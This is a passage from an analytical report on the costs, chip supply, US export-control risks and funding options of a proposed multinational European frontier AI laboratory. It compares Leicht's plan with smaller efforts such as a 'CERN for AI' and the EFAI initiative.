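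The US government would have a clear motive to ban chip sales to allies. In June it restricted Fable 5 over domestic cybersecurity concerns, and a foreign laboratory would be trying to build an equally capable model that American officials could not switch off. Leicht considers such a ban easier to justify than one on sales to China. China might respond by making better chips of its own, but Europe would go without.

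He sees two reasons why the US government might allow the sales. Nvidia wants many customers rather than a few powerful ones, and it has more influence with the administration than Anthropic does. American officials may also expect the project to fail, as earlier European attempts have, and so not try to stop it until the chips are in place.

In case that isn't enough, Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States cut off chips, the coalition would withhold things that American chip companies need, including the chip-printing machines that only ASML makes. The threat would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for continued sales. Leicht admits that this is highly risky, because it uses up the members' best bargaining power to protect one project.

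There are good reasons to doubt the shield. guywj points out that ASML has so far brought Europe almost no influence over American export controls and has attracted more American pressure, because Washington can retaliate in trade, finance and defence. Brookings notes that American rules also cover some foreign-made chip equipment that contains American technology. Much of the leverage belongs to South Korea, which makes a large part of the memory in AI chips, and Japan, which supplies materials and machines for making them. Leicht expects both countries to stay out, which would leave the shield dependent mainly on ASML.

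Brookings would avoid threats altogether. It recommends stockpiling chips, training models more efficiently and supporting manufacturers such as Samsung and Japan's Rapidus, but concedes that none of this would close the gap at the frontier. Japan's own joint effort, a company called Noetra with 44 investors, illustrates the gap because it plans to train its models for robots on only about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

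Chips that have already arrived are safer, though American limits on their use could still apply, as at the EU's gigafactories. A coalition could ignore such limits, but it would then struggle to buy spare parts and the next generation of chips.

The laboratory would depend on America for software too. AI agents now write much of the code at the leading laboratories, and researchers who moved to Europe would work more slowly without them. Leicht's $3 billion is meant to buy access to these agents for the first 18 months, until the project's own models can take over. An American company could refuse to sell access, or the US government could forbid the sale. The project would then fall back on Chinese open models, which he expects would make catching up even harder.

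### Customers after the fourth year

The $500 billion runs out after four years, and the members would then need about $50 billion a year to keep the laboratory the same size. Using Epoch AI's figure for an owner's yearly costs, 5.5 gigawatts would cost about $41 billion, and staff would cost about another $10 billion using Leicht's salary figures. The total is around 75% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

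Leicht expects governments and security-minded companies to be the first customers. He would also let members push their industries towards the joint model, but only if it is as good as the American ones. He thinks a European company may find it harder to sell such a model than to build it. He expects taxpayers to subsidise the laboratory for some time, as they would a defence contractor.

Public purchasing could help more than subsidies. According to Brookings, EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and building work a year. One per cent of that is €20 billion ($23 billion), nearly half of what the laboratory would need. Airbus benefited from advance commitments when airlines ordered its planes before they existed. But most public purchases are things like roads, medicines and school meals, so 1% of the total would be a much larger share of what authorities spend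 on software. World trade rules also restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers, although they allow exceptions for security.

If the model sold, the members would own a valuable company. Leicht compares the arrangement to Airbus and suggests selling some of the shares later. How much money the treasuries recovered would depend on whether private customers freely chose the model, which is the hardest thing to predict.

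### Smaller joint plans

Other joint proposals cost far less, usually because they aim at something other than matching the American laboratories at their own method.

Juijn and colleagues estimate that their "CERN for AI" would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Their breakdown adds up to €31.5 billion: €24.5 billion for 400,000 chips and the buildings around them, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other running costs. Their stated electricity price and usage, however, give about €0.9 billion for energy. The plan would cost around $12 billion a year, nearly seven times as much as CERN. If EU countries alone split the cost in proportion to GDP, each would pay about 0.05% of its GDP a year. Juijn and colleagues report that other versions of the idea would cost from €25 billion to €110 billion.

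The plan was meant to provide competitive computing by 2026. Its chips would have equaled about 900,000 H100s, but OpenAI was already using nearly twice that amount at the end of 2025. The laboratory would also have relied on spreading its effort over several neglected lines of research, with trustworthy AI as the goal. If the research failed, it would have rented out its machines. The International Center for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* later proposed setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, the legal form that EuroHPC JU already has, so that the EU would not have to invent a new kind of institution.

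Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) also want a partnership that takes its own technical path. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, their memo behind the OECD article, gives no total budget. They project that in 2028 the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest computing cluster $20.6 billion, and stress that a laboratory may pay for several of each in a year. They also counted on five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first to open around mid-2028. They argue that even a partnership that fell short of the frontier would leave its members with experienced researchers, good data and useful infrastructure.

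Leicht rejects such compromises. He argues that if America restricts access to its best models, a weaker joint model won't protect anyone, and if America keeps selling access, importing is cheaper. His argument is too sweeping, because a weaker model is good enough for many public services. New methods may fail, but a coalition can afford to risk $12 billion far more easily than $125 billion.

Brookings' estimate is closer to his in size: several hundred billion dollars over several years for a joint effort in physical and industrial AI, such as software for robots, power grids and hospitals. The money would also pay for energy, chip production and the adaptation of factories, so the figure is not a training budget. Brookings acknowledges that existing European and national funding instruments could provide only tens of billions.

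Governments have so far agreed to still smaller sums. In September 2026, 19 EU states backed a joint industrial AI project worth more than €10 billion (Krempl, 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*). On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the French presidency's statement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). EFAI is a non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing time with private money. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

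Private partners have promised €800 million of that over five years, or about $180 million a year, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article written by AI agents, adds that the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and that members would contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year. At $2 an hour, that computing is worth $200 million a year. If the chips were H100s running at 35% utilisation, one run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would use EFAI's entire allowance for four years.
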